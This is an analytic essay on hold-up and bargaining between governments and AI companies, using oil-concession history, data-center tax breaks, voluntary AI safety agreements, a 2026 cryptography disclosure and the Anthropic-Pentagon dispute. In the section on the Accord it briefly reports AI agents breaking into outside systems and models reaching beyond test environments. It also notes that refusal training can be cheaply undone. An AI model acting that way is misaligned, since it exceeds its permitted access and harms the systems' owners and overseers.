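In that example the temptation is the same every year. It is stronger when one side has to invest heavily first, because the other can then demand better terms. Economists call this hold-up. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example. A supplier can spend $8,000 adapting a machine for one customer, which raises its value to that customer from $10,000 to $22,000. Nobody else wants the adapted version. Once the supplier has spent the money, the customer can offer $1,000. The supplier accepts and loses $7,000, because refusing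 would mean losing the full $8,000. A supplier who expects this won't adapt the machine, and the two forgo a joint gain of $4,000.

A contract can help by giving the customer an option to buy the machine at $15,000. The customer will use the option only if the supplier has adapted the machine, and the supplier then earns $7,000. But the customer may threaten to let the option lapse unless the supplier lowers the price, and a government can also change the law that governs the contract.

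The obsolescing bargain is a hold-up problem between a multinational company and its host country. The economist Raymond Vernon introduced the idea in his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes how the company's assets become hostages.

Oil concessions in the Middle East are the standard evidence. In 1901 the shah of Iran gave the British financier William Knox D'Arcy a sixty-year concession for £20,000 in cash, £20,000 in stocks and 16% of annual profits, according to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Anglo-Persian Oil Company*. D'Arcy took a risk, since his company did not strike a rich well until 1908. By 1932 the terms looked bad to Iran, because the company had declared a royalty of £366,782 for the previous year while paying the British government nearly £1 million in income tax. Iran cancelled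 the concession that November.

A new sixty-year deal in 1933 guaranteed Iran a minimum payment of £750,000. In return, Iran gave up its right to annul the deal by legislation, and its parliament ratified the terms. In 1951 the parliament passed a law nationalizing the industry anyway. Over the previous 39 years, the company had paid Iran £118 million, while the British government, which owned a majority of the shares, had received £224 million in taxes and dividends.

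The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company's home government protected it better than its written agreement with Iran did. The International Court of Justice ruled in July 1952 that it had no jurisdiction, because the agreement was between Iran and a foreign company rather than two states. Britain used threats and a blockade to stop Iran from selling its oil abroad, and in August 1953 a coup removed the prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh. The settlement of 1954 gave the company 40% of Iranian oil and American companies another 40%.

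Saudi Arabia changed its bargain just as thoroughly without such a fight. American oil companies owned Aramco, which operated under a 1933 concession. According to the State Department, Aramco and the kingdom agreed on 30 December 1950 to share profits equally. Time magazine put the kingdom's share for 1950 at $90 million of $180 million, compared with $60 million under the old royalty. The government bought its first 25% of the company in 1973, according to MEED's *Saudi Aramco*. It negotiated to buy the rest over the decade, and Arab News' *How Aramco fueled Saudi-US ties* reports that the owners were happy to get some return.

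Both governments ended up with much more than the first deal had given them, as Vernon would have expected. Unlike the British company, Aramco's owners kept agreeing to new terms. The British company, by then called Anglo-Iranian, had agreed in 1949 to raise its royalty from four to six shillings a ton, but that looked stingy after the news of Aramco's equal split. A bargain that allows for revision probably lasts longer than one that a dissatisfied government must either accept or break.

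How quickly a state can use a company's sunk investments as leverage varies from place to place. *The Geoeconomics of Contract Enforcement* (Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez, 2026) shows how much the protection of foreign companies depended on military force. The United States, Britain and France carried out about 2.4 military interventions a year until 1967, and about one a year afterwards. Expropriations of foreign companies across all industries then rose from around 15 to 40 a year.

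### Does AI follow the oil pattern?

Data centers at least partly keep companies and states from breaking the bargain. Companies invested more than $80 billion in Virginia's data centers in two years, and the state attributes at least 90% of that to a sales-tax exemption, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Virginia had promised the exemption until 2035, but in 2026 the state senate tried to repeal it. The governor and others objected that repeal would break a contract. According to *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* (Aton, 2026), the compromise formally keeps the exemption, worth nearly $2 billion a year, but takes back about 30% of that value through a two-year tax of up to $600 million a year on the centers' electricity use.

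As in Virginia, officials in more than ten states have cut back tax breaks for data centers or are trying to, according to Hindustan Times' *States That Gave Data Centers Billions in Tax Breaks*. New Jersey cancelled the remaining $250 million of a tax credit that its senate had approved unanimously two years earlier. An Ohio legislator wants to renegotiate contracts the state has already signed with Amazon, Meta and Google.

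A data center differs from an oil field because its owner replaces the computer equipment every few years. Each time, the company decides whether to keep investing, so a state that breaks its word may lose the next investment. Replacement also gives the state something new to tax. Washington State has ended its tax exemption for replacement servers, and the governor's office expected the change to raise $60 million a year, according to *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* (Robinson, 2026).

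A government that takes over an oil field owns oil that will still be valuable in ten years. If it took over an AI company's data centers, it would get buildings, chips and perhaps a copy of the current model, which would soon fall behind newer ones if the researchers left. Each new generation of models therefore gives the state a new reason to cooperate with the company, whereas a state has less reason to cooperate with an oil company once the oil has been found.

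The Pentagon's need for new models protects the AI industry better than it protects any one company, because the Pentagon can choose among several suppliers. A single company could lose bargaining power even while the industry gained it. The protection would also weaken if AI progress slowed, because the copy of a model a government already had would stay useful for longer.

Governments can suffer hold-up too. Once an agency has built its software and trained its staff around one model, it cannot recover that investment, and the supplier can ask for a higher price or tighter restrictions. A second supplier would limit that risk, though the agency would have to pay to maintain systems for both.

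### Courts and legislation

American courts can award damages when the government breaks a contract. Federal regulators had let savings institutions count goodwill toward their required capital in return for taking on liabilities that the government would otherwise have had to cover as insurer. Congress then changed the capital rules. In *United States v. Winstar Corp* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for breach of contract, reasoning that an award of damages would not stop Congress from changing the law. According to the holding on Fed Circuit Blog's page about the case, the contracts had put the risk of such a change on the government. A company can therefore get some protection against new laws by signing a contract that assigns that risk to the government. If the law changes, the company gets money, but not the permit or access it bargained for.

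The government can usually end an ordinary federal contract for its own convenience, according to the Congressional Research Service. Suppliers have no matching right, according to the GAO, the audit office of Congress. The law firm Pillsbury notes that they also cannot recover lost profits after a lawful termination. Agencies use this power often. The Department of Government Efficiency reported 13,440 terminated contracts, worth about $61 billion, by early January 2026, according to Haynes Boone's *Limitations on the Government's Right to Terminate Government Contracts for Convenience*. An AI company could therefore hire staff and adapt a model for one agency, then lose that agency's business without any breach of contract.

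Legislation is harder to undo than an executive order, since a new president cannot rescind a statute alone. It can also help a company keep its promises, because a safety rule that binds every competitor removes much of the pressure to neglect safety. But a legislature generally cannot stop its successors from changing their minds, as Iran's parliament and New Jersey's senate showed.

### Reputation

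A government that cheats one company may have to pay the next one more. After Virginia's deal, the data-center industry's trade group said the state was "no longer a reliable partner", and projects may now move to states that have kept their tax breaks, such as Indiana, West Virginia and Wyoming. A company likewise has to consider how its other customers will react before it cuts one off.

Reputation is a weak deterrent when everyone misbehaves at once. Other states were also considering restrictions, which weakened the companies' threat to leave Virginia and let its senators press their demand. Reputation is also a weak deterrent when a competitor would gladly take over the contract. The Pentagon would have worried more about how it treated Anthropic if other developers had then refused to sell to the Pentagon.

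Voters may not punish a broken promise either. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish their leaders for breaking promises to foreign adversaries if the country seemed to gain by it. Voters may be similarly forgiving of broken promises to rich companies. In Independence, Missouri, the electoral penalty fell on a supporter of the bargain, a city council member who lost his seat after voting for billions in tax incentives for a data center.

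### Staged exchange

Companies can reduce the temptation to seize an investment by making it in stages. Paltseva and colleagues model a government that may keep its deal with a foreign company or try to take all of the company's profit. Call the profit *R*, and let *e* be the chance that courts or an outside power uphold the contract. The government keeps the deal if

δ*V* ≥ (1 − *e*)*R*,

where *V* is what it expects from the relationship from the next period on. If the profit is 100 and the contract has a 40% chance of surviving a seizure, the relationship must be worth at least 60 to the government in today's terms. With no enforcement at all, it must be worth 100. The company can meet this condition by investing little at first, which keeps *R* small, and by promising the government higher taxes later, which raises *V*.

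Oil companies seem to have done this. Paltseva and colleagues studied 7,450 oil and gas fields that started production between 1960 and 1999. After the American, British and French governments became less willing to intervene, firms from those countries delayed production in countries with weak institutions by about three years on average. Firms from other rich countries did not change their behavior in the same way. Host governments' share of the profits rose by about 20 percentage points.

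An AI company could similarly build one part of a data center at a time, or give a government access to each new model only after the government had kept its word about the last one. But this causes delay, which Paltseva and colleagues estimate loses each oil country more than $1 billion a year in revenue. Delay would particularly hurt a company that thinks it is in a race. Staging also does little when one step matters more than all the others, because a government that already has the decisive model has less to gain by keeping its word.

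The oil study also suggests that a very generous tax break may be bad for the company that gets it, because a government has little to lose by breaking its promises to a business that brings in little revenue. American states have much stronger courts than the countries where the delays occurred, but the argument may still apply to Ohio. Amazon says it has invested nearly $40 billion in data centers there since 2015 and paid almost $11 million in state property taxes and fees last year.

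### Mutual dependence

Each side has more reason to keep a bargain if it would be badly off without the other. In the repeated game, cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 0.5 when each side gets 2 a year after a breakdown. That minimum falls to 0.4 if each gets 0 and rises to 0.8 if each gets 5. So a second supplier, which protects the government against hold-up, also makes it easier for the government to abandon the bargain.

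*A Cooperative Venture*, a conference paper on Aramco and the US government in the early 1950s, describes a bargain held together by mutual dependence. Washington wanted secure oil, the company wanted profits and protection, and each covered some of the other's risks in a relationship of "mutual insurance". The bargain held because neither had an easy substitute for the other. But a company and a state that depend on each other equally today may not do so next year, and the side that finds a substitute first can renegotiate.

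Politicians can also become dependent on a company's profits. In *The Politics of Property Rights* (2003), Stephen Haber, Armando Razo and Noel Maurer asked why people invested in Mexico under the dictator Porfirio Díaz, who dominated the country from 1876 to 1911. A government strong enough to protect investors' property was also strong enough to take it. According to Wasserman's *It's Not Personal ... It's Strictly Business* (2005), they concluded that Díaz protected only a select group's property and gave powerful people a share in the proceeds.

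Banking shows how this worked. Díaz's government could not collect enough tax, and it could not borrow in Europe because Mexico had defaulted on earlier loans. It therefore gave one bank, Banamex, a near monopoly over federal finances and the right to issue banknotes in exchange for a large line of credit. An 1897 law let each state governor award a single bank charter, which always went to the governor's political allies. If Díaz had then seized the banks' wealth, he would have made enemies of the governors, whom he needed to stay in power.

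The promise was believable only to insiders. Other companies had trouble borrowing because the banks lent mainly to their own directors' businesses. The arrangement also depended on the people who enforced it. During the revolution that began in 1910, armed factions took forced loans, and the winning side seized the metal reserves of several important banks and closed two-thirds of all banks. The governments of the 1920s rebuilt the system with new insiders, including President Plutarco Elías Calles, who received large loans from the new national bank.

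A government could make its promises to a few AI companies more believable in the same way, for instance by giving officials' allies a financial interest in those companies. Equity stakes held openly by the state would have some of the same effect. Nothing in the Mexican case suggests that smaller companies or the public would get the same protection. Such a system rewards officials for favoring insiders, so it is hard to distinguish from capture.

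### Costly signals

A side can also try to prove that it will keep its word by doing something that would be too expensive for a cheat. Patell and Guest doubt that spending money up front is enough when the gain from cheating is large. They are considering how the United States could reassure rival states, but the same reasoning applies between companies and governments. A company that plans to exploit a government later has as much reason as an honest company to spend money on winning that government's trust now, and perhaps more, because it expects a larger gain.

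They find more promise in having each party put up something it gets back by behaving well, such as a deposit in escrow. In the repeated game with a 50% chance of ending each year, keeping the bargain was worth about 10.9 and breaking it about 11.6. If each side had deposited 1 with a neutral third party and would lose that deposit by breaking the bargain, both would do better to keep the bargain. A company might deposit a working copy of its model, which the third party would release to the government if the company cut off service in breach of the bargain.

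The deposit has to grow with the payoff from betrayal. If an AI leap raised that payoff to 20, the deposit would have to be more than 10. Patell and Guest also note that governments have almost no experience with escrow for this purpose. The two sides would need a holder whom the government could not simply order to return the money, and such a holder is hard to find within that government's own territory.

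### Outside verification

None of these supports works well if one side can cheat in secret. Splitting oil profits equally required someone to calculate them, and American officials planned to ask Aramco in January 1951 whether the Saudis would be allowed to see its books. Iran had already learned that an inspector's loyalties matter. In 1920 Sydney Armitage-Smith, a British Treasury official, found that Anglo-Persian had underpaid Iran, but he then proposed an interpretation of the concession that Iran rejected as unfavorable. The British government owned most of the company at the time.

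AI companies are harder to inspect than oil companies. Patell and Guest separate two claims that an inspector might have to check: that the known models lack some dangerous ability or tendency, and that no powerful secret models exist. Inspectors would have to track large amounts of computing power to check for secret models. Even a good test of a known model can go out of date quickly, because anyone with access to the model's weights can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse certain requests. Outside audits like those companies accepted in the Accord would therefore have to continue after a model's release. It is also hard for a company to check how a government uses its model, because much of the most sensitive use is classified.

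## What have governments and AI companies agreed so far?

The main safety agreements between the US government and AI companies are all voluntary. A company that breaks one faces no published penalty, so the agreements depend mostly on reputation and on both sides wanting to keep working together. What the companies provide varies more, from a public promise to weeks of access to an unreleased model.

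### The 2023 commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration published safety commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Others, including Apple and Palantir, joined later, bringing the total to 16. The companies promised to test the security of their systems internally and externally, make progress toward sharing information, and develop technology for detecting AI-generated content, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*.

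The companies seem to have received little in return for their commitments beyond the White House's public approval. Little in the commitments could be enforced, because they contained no explicit rules and mostly concerned future work. Much of what outsiders learned about compliance came from the companies themselves. Google published an update on its progress in 2023, and Salesforce reported a year later that it had improved its testing and reduced toxic output in one feature.

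After a year, MIT Technology Review checked the commitments and found some progress on red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its flaws), cybersecurity, protection against disloyal insiders, research on risks to society, and watermarks for AI-generated content. The companies had more left to do on publicly reporting what their systems could do and on giving outsiders a way to report problems. They may have kept the promises that suited them, since better security protects a company's own property while public reporting mainly helps other people. Watermarking fits that explanation less well. FedScoop cautions that the companies might have done much of this work without any pledge.

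After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would stick to the commitments, and only some said they would. Inflection AI said its commitments remained in place, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expected companies to feel less federal pressure to act in the public interest. Anthropic continued to let the government test its models, so a company's silence didn't necessarily mean it had given up the work.

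### Testing before release

In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memorandums of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, an office that the Biden administration had set up inside the Commerce Department. According to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*, the institute would get access to new models before and after their release, test their abilities and risks, and suggest how to make them safer.

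The companies gave up some secrecy and got expert testing in return. OpenAI may also have wanted a single federal tester, which could well be easier for a company to deal with than different demands from each state. California was considering its own AI safety bill at the time, and when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the agreement, he stressed that testing should happen at the national level.

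A memorandum of understanding usually records the parties' intentions without binding them, so a company that stopped sharing its models would probably face no legal consequences. The testing still outlasted the administration that started it. Trump repealed the Biden order that created the institute, but the office survived as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later signed agreements with it as well, according to the newsletter Superintelligence, and Microsoft signed one with the British government on the same day. All five companies had submitted models for security testing by June 2026, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

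The testing may have lasted partly because neither side had much to gain by ending it. In the repeated game described earlier, cooperation is easiest to sustain when the gain from breaking a bargain is small. It is less clear whether the testing has changed any release, because the center offers feedback and the company decides what to do with it.

### The June 2026 executive order

The White House considered going much further in spring 2026. An early draft of an executive order proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. Trump planned to sign a draft on 21 May but abruptly decided not to, concerned that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness. He signed the final order on 2 June without a public ceremony. It kept many features of the May draft, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates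 Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026), but made the review voluntary.

Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, runs classified tests of how well a model can carry out or support cyberattacks. Developers can use these tests to assess their models, and the results identify which are "covered frontier models". Developers of those models can then give the government access for up to 30 days before release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the tests as part of a substantial institutional structure behind a framework that is voluntary in form.

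Early access is meant to give defenders a head start. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes access for "trusted partners" who would use it to strengthen cybersecurity. The order also sets up a clearinghouse in which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can work with the government to find and fix software flaws. The government also wants to supply AI security tools to organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

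A company could lose up to a month this way, which might set it back in a close race. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the delay. In return for taking part, which is voluntary, a company can use tests that it could not build without classified knowledge. It also gets a written assurance that the order authorizes no mandatory licensing, pre-clearance or permits for AI models.

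Government review may be much stricter in practice than on paper. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally delays them. He also reported that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He compared this to a secret regulatory regime and could not fully explain why officials keep it hidden.

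VandeHei did not name the models, so it is hard to know how often this happens or whether the NSA acts through the June order. But his report is consistent with the executives' reported belief that the government expects them to use the voluntary process. The government also imposed export controls on two Anthropic models in the same month, which would have given other developers a good reason to volunteer.

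### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The Accord followed a series of incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed tests in which their models reached beyond the test environment, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Earlier in September, Amodei had called on leading companies to slow down, and Trump had rebuked him on social media. The midterm elections were also approaching, and more than seven in ten voters said in a Quinnipiac University poll that they preferred candidates who backed stricter limits on AI.

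On 29 September nearly two dozen technology executives had lunch with Trump at the White House. Six of them signed the Accord: Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for the chip designer Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder also attended, but neither company signed. That day Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so its use in the Accord's title does not mean that the Accord covers only AI far beyond human ability.

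Its text fits on a page, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of it. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
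2. **An internal team.** These employees make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

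The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the four steps into law later, and committed to taking them whether or not that happens.

The Accord has no penalties or enforcement mechanism, and it does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply (NDTV Profit, 2026). Business Standard adds that there is no common auditor or testing method. Unless the signatories agree otherwise, each company will presumably pick its own auditor. An auditor that hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, and two companies could both report success after passing quite different tests.

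Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. He argued partly from reputation, telling reporters that "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," and predicted that the companies would police each other (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Nothing in the four layers lets one company inspect another's models, so although rivals have a motive to expose each other's failures, they would mostly learn of them when the public did. Trump also said that the Justice Department and the FBI already provide regulation "automatically". Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, described the Accord more modestly, as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments.

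Senator Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, responded that Trump was not serious about the risks of AI. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, saw a "giant loophole" and asked who would audit the auditors. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, so she would profit from stricter rules about who may do them. Her question is still a good one, because the Accord has no equivalent of the public board that Congress created in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere.

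The companies mostly got restraint from the government. On the morning of the lunch, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), and he later called the Accord "a form of protection". Trump got a way to respond to public worry without passing a law. He also said the executives had agreed to do more for communities near data centers, by supporting local schools or reducing energy costs, though the four layers do not cover this.

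The Accord had no deadlines at first. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, chaired by director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal policy, with a report on AI's risks and opportunities due within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) lists the deadlines that the Force and the six companies set at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls.

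The companies also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to the White House, as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors' work has no deadline, so a company could meet the December deadline for auditing by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet examined anything.

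### The cryptography case of December 2026

By the time of that meeting, the government and the companies were also dealing with a more urgent problem involving cryptography, which protects most communication on the internet by scrambling it so that only someone with the right key can read it. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the methods in use. VandeHei reports that private talks with the administration began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were advancing faster than expected. The companies had not broken the encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

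On 2 December the NSA and two other federal cyber offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA's separate advice sounded more urgent. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, it also told them to find and remove several unapproved methods, including some widely used to secure websites. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the agency also advised isolating and monitoring any system that operators cannot fix at once.

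Eight technology companies backed the advice that day. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

In a joint statement published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government on what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026). They said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, and that they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. The White House circulated the statement, and Clayton called cooperation between the companies and the government essential.

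The US government and the companies seem to have disagreed about whether the research should continue. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend it. VandeHei likewise reports that the administration asked for a pause, and that it is unclear whether every company agreed. The joint statement announced no pause. It endorsed cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. AFP took this as apparent confirmation that the companies were continuing the research.

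Disclosure was easier to agree on than a pause because both sides gained from it and gave up little. The government got a warning, and the companies got its help in persuading everyone else to upgrade. During a pause, the companies would have lost research time while competitors elsewhere continued. A pause would also have been hard to verify, since work on cryptography can look much like other mathematical research.

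The disagreement depends largely on whether a foreign rival would find the weaknesses itself before it could steal them. Officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the companies' work. If theft is quicker, each additional result a company stores makes the problem worse. But research gives defenders time they would otherwise lose if rivals are close to making the same discoveries. Neither side has published evidence that would settle this.

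The case for pausing attack research is stronger for encryption methods already known to be weak. Defenders know enough to replace them, so a better attack would mostly help attackers. The case is weaker for the replacements, because researchers need to attack those to learn whether they are safe. In the same week, Anthropic announced an attack that quantum computers could use against some post-quantum encryption, though such attacks remain largely hypothetical. The two sides could therefore have agreed to pause attack research on the old methods and continue testing the new ones. No public account shows whether they discussed this.

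### Which agreements changed conduct?

The table compares the terms. The entries on what companies gain are partly a matter of judgement.

| Agreement | Company gives | Company gets | Who checks | If the company breaks it or declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 commitments | Promises on testing, information sharing and detection of AI content | White House approval | Mostly the companies and journalists | No set penalty |
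| CAISI testing agreements, from 2024 | Access to models before and after release | Expert feedback | CAISI tests the models | Probably no legal consequence |
| June 2026 order | Up to 30 days of access before release | Use of classified tests; no license requirement | NSA and other agencies | No formal penalty, though officials reportedly slow some models |
| The Accord | Four layers of controls and audits | Restraint from new rules | Internal team, hired auditor, board committee | No penalty |
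| Cryptography disclosures, 2026 | Early warning; secrecy about methods | Help in warning others; a say in timing | NSA and CAISI received the findings | No published terms |

The cryptography disclosures had the clearest effect. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their move to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, and the NSA issued its public warning sooner than the companies had expected. The discovery probably caused much of this, because no company wants its systems exposed. The cooperation mainly affected how quickly and carefully everyone else was told.

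The CAISI agreements also changed conduct, because they gave a government office access to models, which it had no general power to demand. The change was smaller for Anthropic, which had already let Britain's AI Safety Institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and share the results with the American institute. The June order may have had a larger effect than either. If VandeHei is right that officials have blocked or pulled back several models, the government is influencing releases, which feedback alone might not do. But that influence could come from informal pressure that would exist without the order.

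Much of the Accord restates what some companies had already promised. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reports that several signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had committed to independent evaluators before signing. The Accord may have changed the government's position more than the companies'. Officials had distrusted the leading evaluators, partly because many had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favor slowing AI down. David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience", and he attended the lunch where the president endorsed them.

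The Accord would change the companies' conduct too if an audit led one of them to delay a model or repair its controls. Outsiders should learn early in 2027 whether all six have hired auditors. They may not learn what the auditors find, because the Accord sends the reports to a committee of each company's board.

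## What happened when bargaining broke down in 2026?

Anthropic fought the US government twice in 2026, first over what the Pentagon could do with Claude and then over who could use the company's two newest models. The first fight became public in February and is still in court. The second lasted eighteen days in June.

### From contract to ultimatum

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, apparently without serious trouble. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis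 and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could choose and strike a target on its own. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing either limit, so it relied on the Pentagon to comply.

In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted on broader rights covering "all lawful uses", according to Anthropic's account in a court filing described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions. Between December and early March, Amodei traded emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

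Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. The second objection would have applied even to a perfectly reliable model.

On 9 January, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. The order made a compromise harder because an exception for Anthropic would have broken a department-wide rule, and other suppliers could have asked for the same exception.

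The two sides still disagree about whether Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations. Michael stated in the lawsuit that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, swore that the company never sought a role in approving operations. *Anthropic vs DoW 6: The Court Rules* reports that Anthropic offered contract language disclaiming "any right to control or veto lawful Department of War operational decision-making" (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). Both accounts could be true, because a general promise not to interfere would be little help to an officer who had to call Anthropic before doing one of the two prohibited things.

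A military operation in January made the distrust worse. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that media reports in the court record identify it as the capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive commented to a Pentagon software contractor on Claude's use in the operation, and Michael took this as questioning whether that use was proper. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. This is a small example of the private information problem. The Pentagon could not easily tell a harmless question from an early sign of trouble, and a troublesome supplier would have offered the same reassurance.

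On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, it would either be designated a supply chain risk and excluded from work with other agencies and the Pentagon's partners, or be compelled under the Defense Production Act. These make more sense as bargaining threats than as judgments about Claude, because designation implies that Claude is too dangerous to use, while compulsion implies that it is too important to lose.

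Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump posted his order to all federal agencies at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline. Hegseth then announced the designation in his own post. He went well beyond it by saying that no company that did business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to the military.

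A threat can only change a company's mind if the company can escape the penalty by giving in, so acting before the deadline was a mistake. Judge Lin pointed to a deeper problem. The government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract said. If so, signing the Pentagon's terms would not have removed the danger, yet Hegseth's ultimatum suggested that signing would have been enough. The ultimatum is probably the better guide to what would have happened if Anthropic had signed, and it fits poorly with the lawyers' claim that the designation was about sabotage.

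The negotiations continued after the designation. On 2 March Michael, who was negotiating the contract, finished a four-page risk assessment that called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". The assessment justified designating the company as a penalty for not reaching a deal, and Hegseth formally did so on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

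If Michael meant what he wrote, there was probably a bargain that both sides preferred to a fight, but they fought anyway. Private information does not explain this well, because the two sides had exchanged drafts for three months. The division within the government explains it better. Lin saw a private negotiation going fairly well at the same time as a public punishment.

Anthropic estimated that the full set of punitive measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the maximum value of the contract. Over a hundred corporate customers contacted the company because they worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

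### Why OpenAI got a deal

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours and said its models would also be kept out of domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had apparently accepted the same restrictions it had just punished another company for demanding.

The contracts differed in who decided what the limits meant. OpenAI's published terms allow the Pentagon to use the company's models for all lawful purposes and tie the limits to existing law and Pentagon policy, whereas Anthropic's limits applied whether or not the law allowed the use. Hegseth's January order made terms like OpenAI's almost unavoidable for any company that wanted a contract.

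Suppose the law lets an agency buy location data on millions of Americans, and the agency wants a model to turn the data into profiles of individuals. Anthropic could object that this was mass surveillance, which its contract prohibited, but a company whose contract only required uses to be legal would have no such objection. Autonomous weapons raise a similar problem because the Pentagon writes much of its own policy on them. A limit tied to that policy could loosen if the Pentagon loosened the policy, unless the contract specified the version in force at signing.

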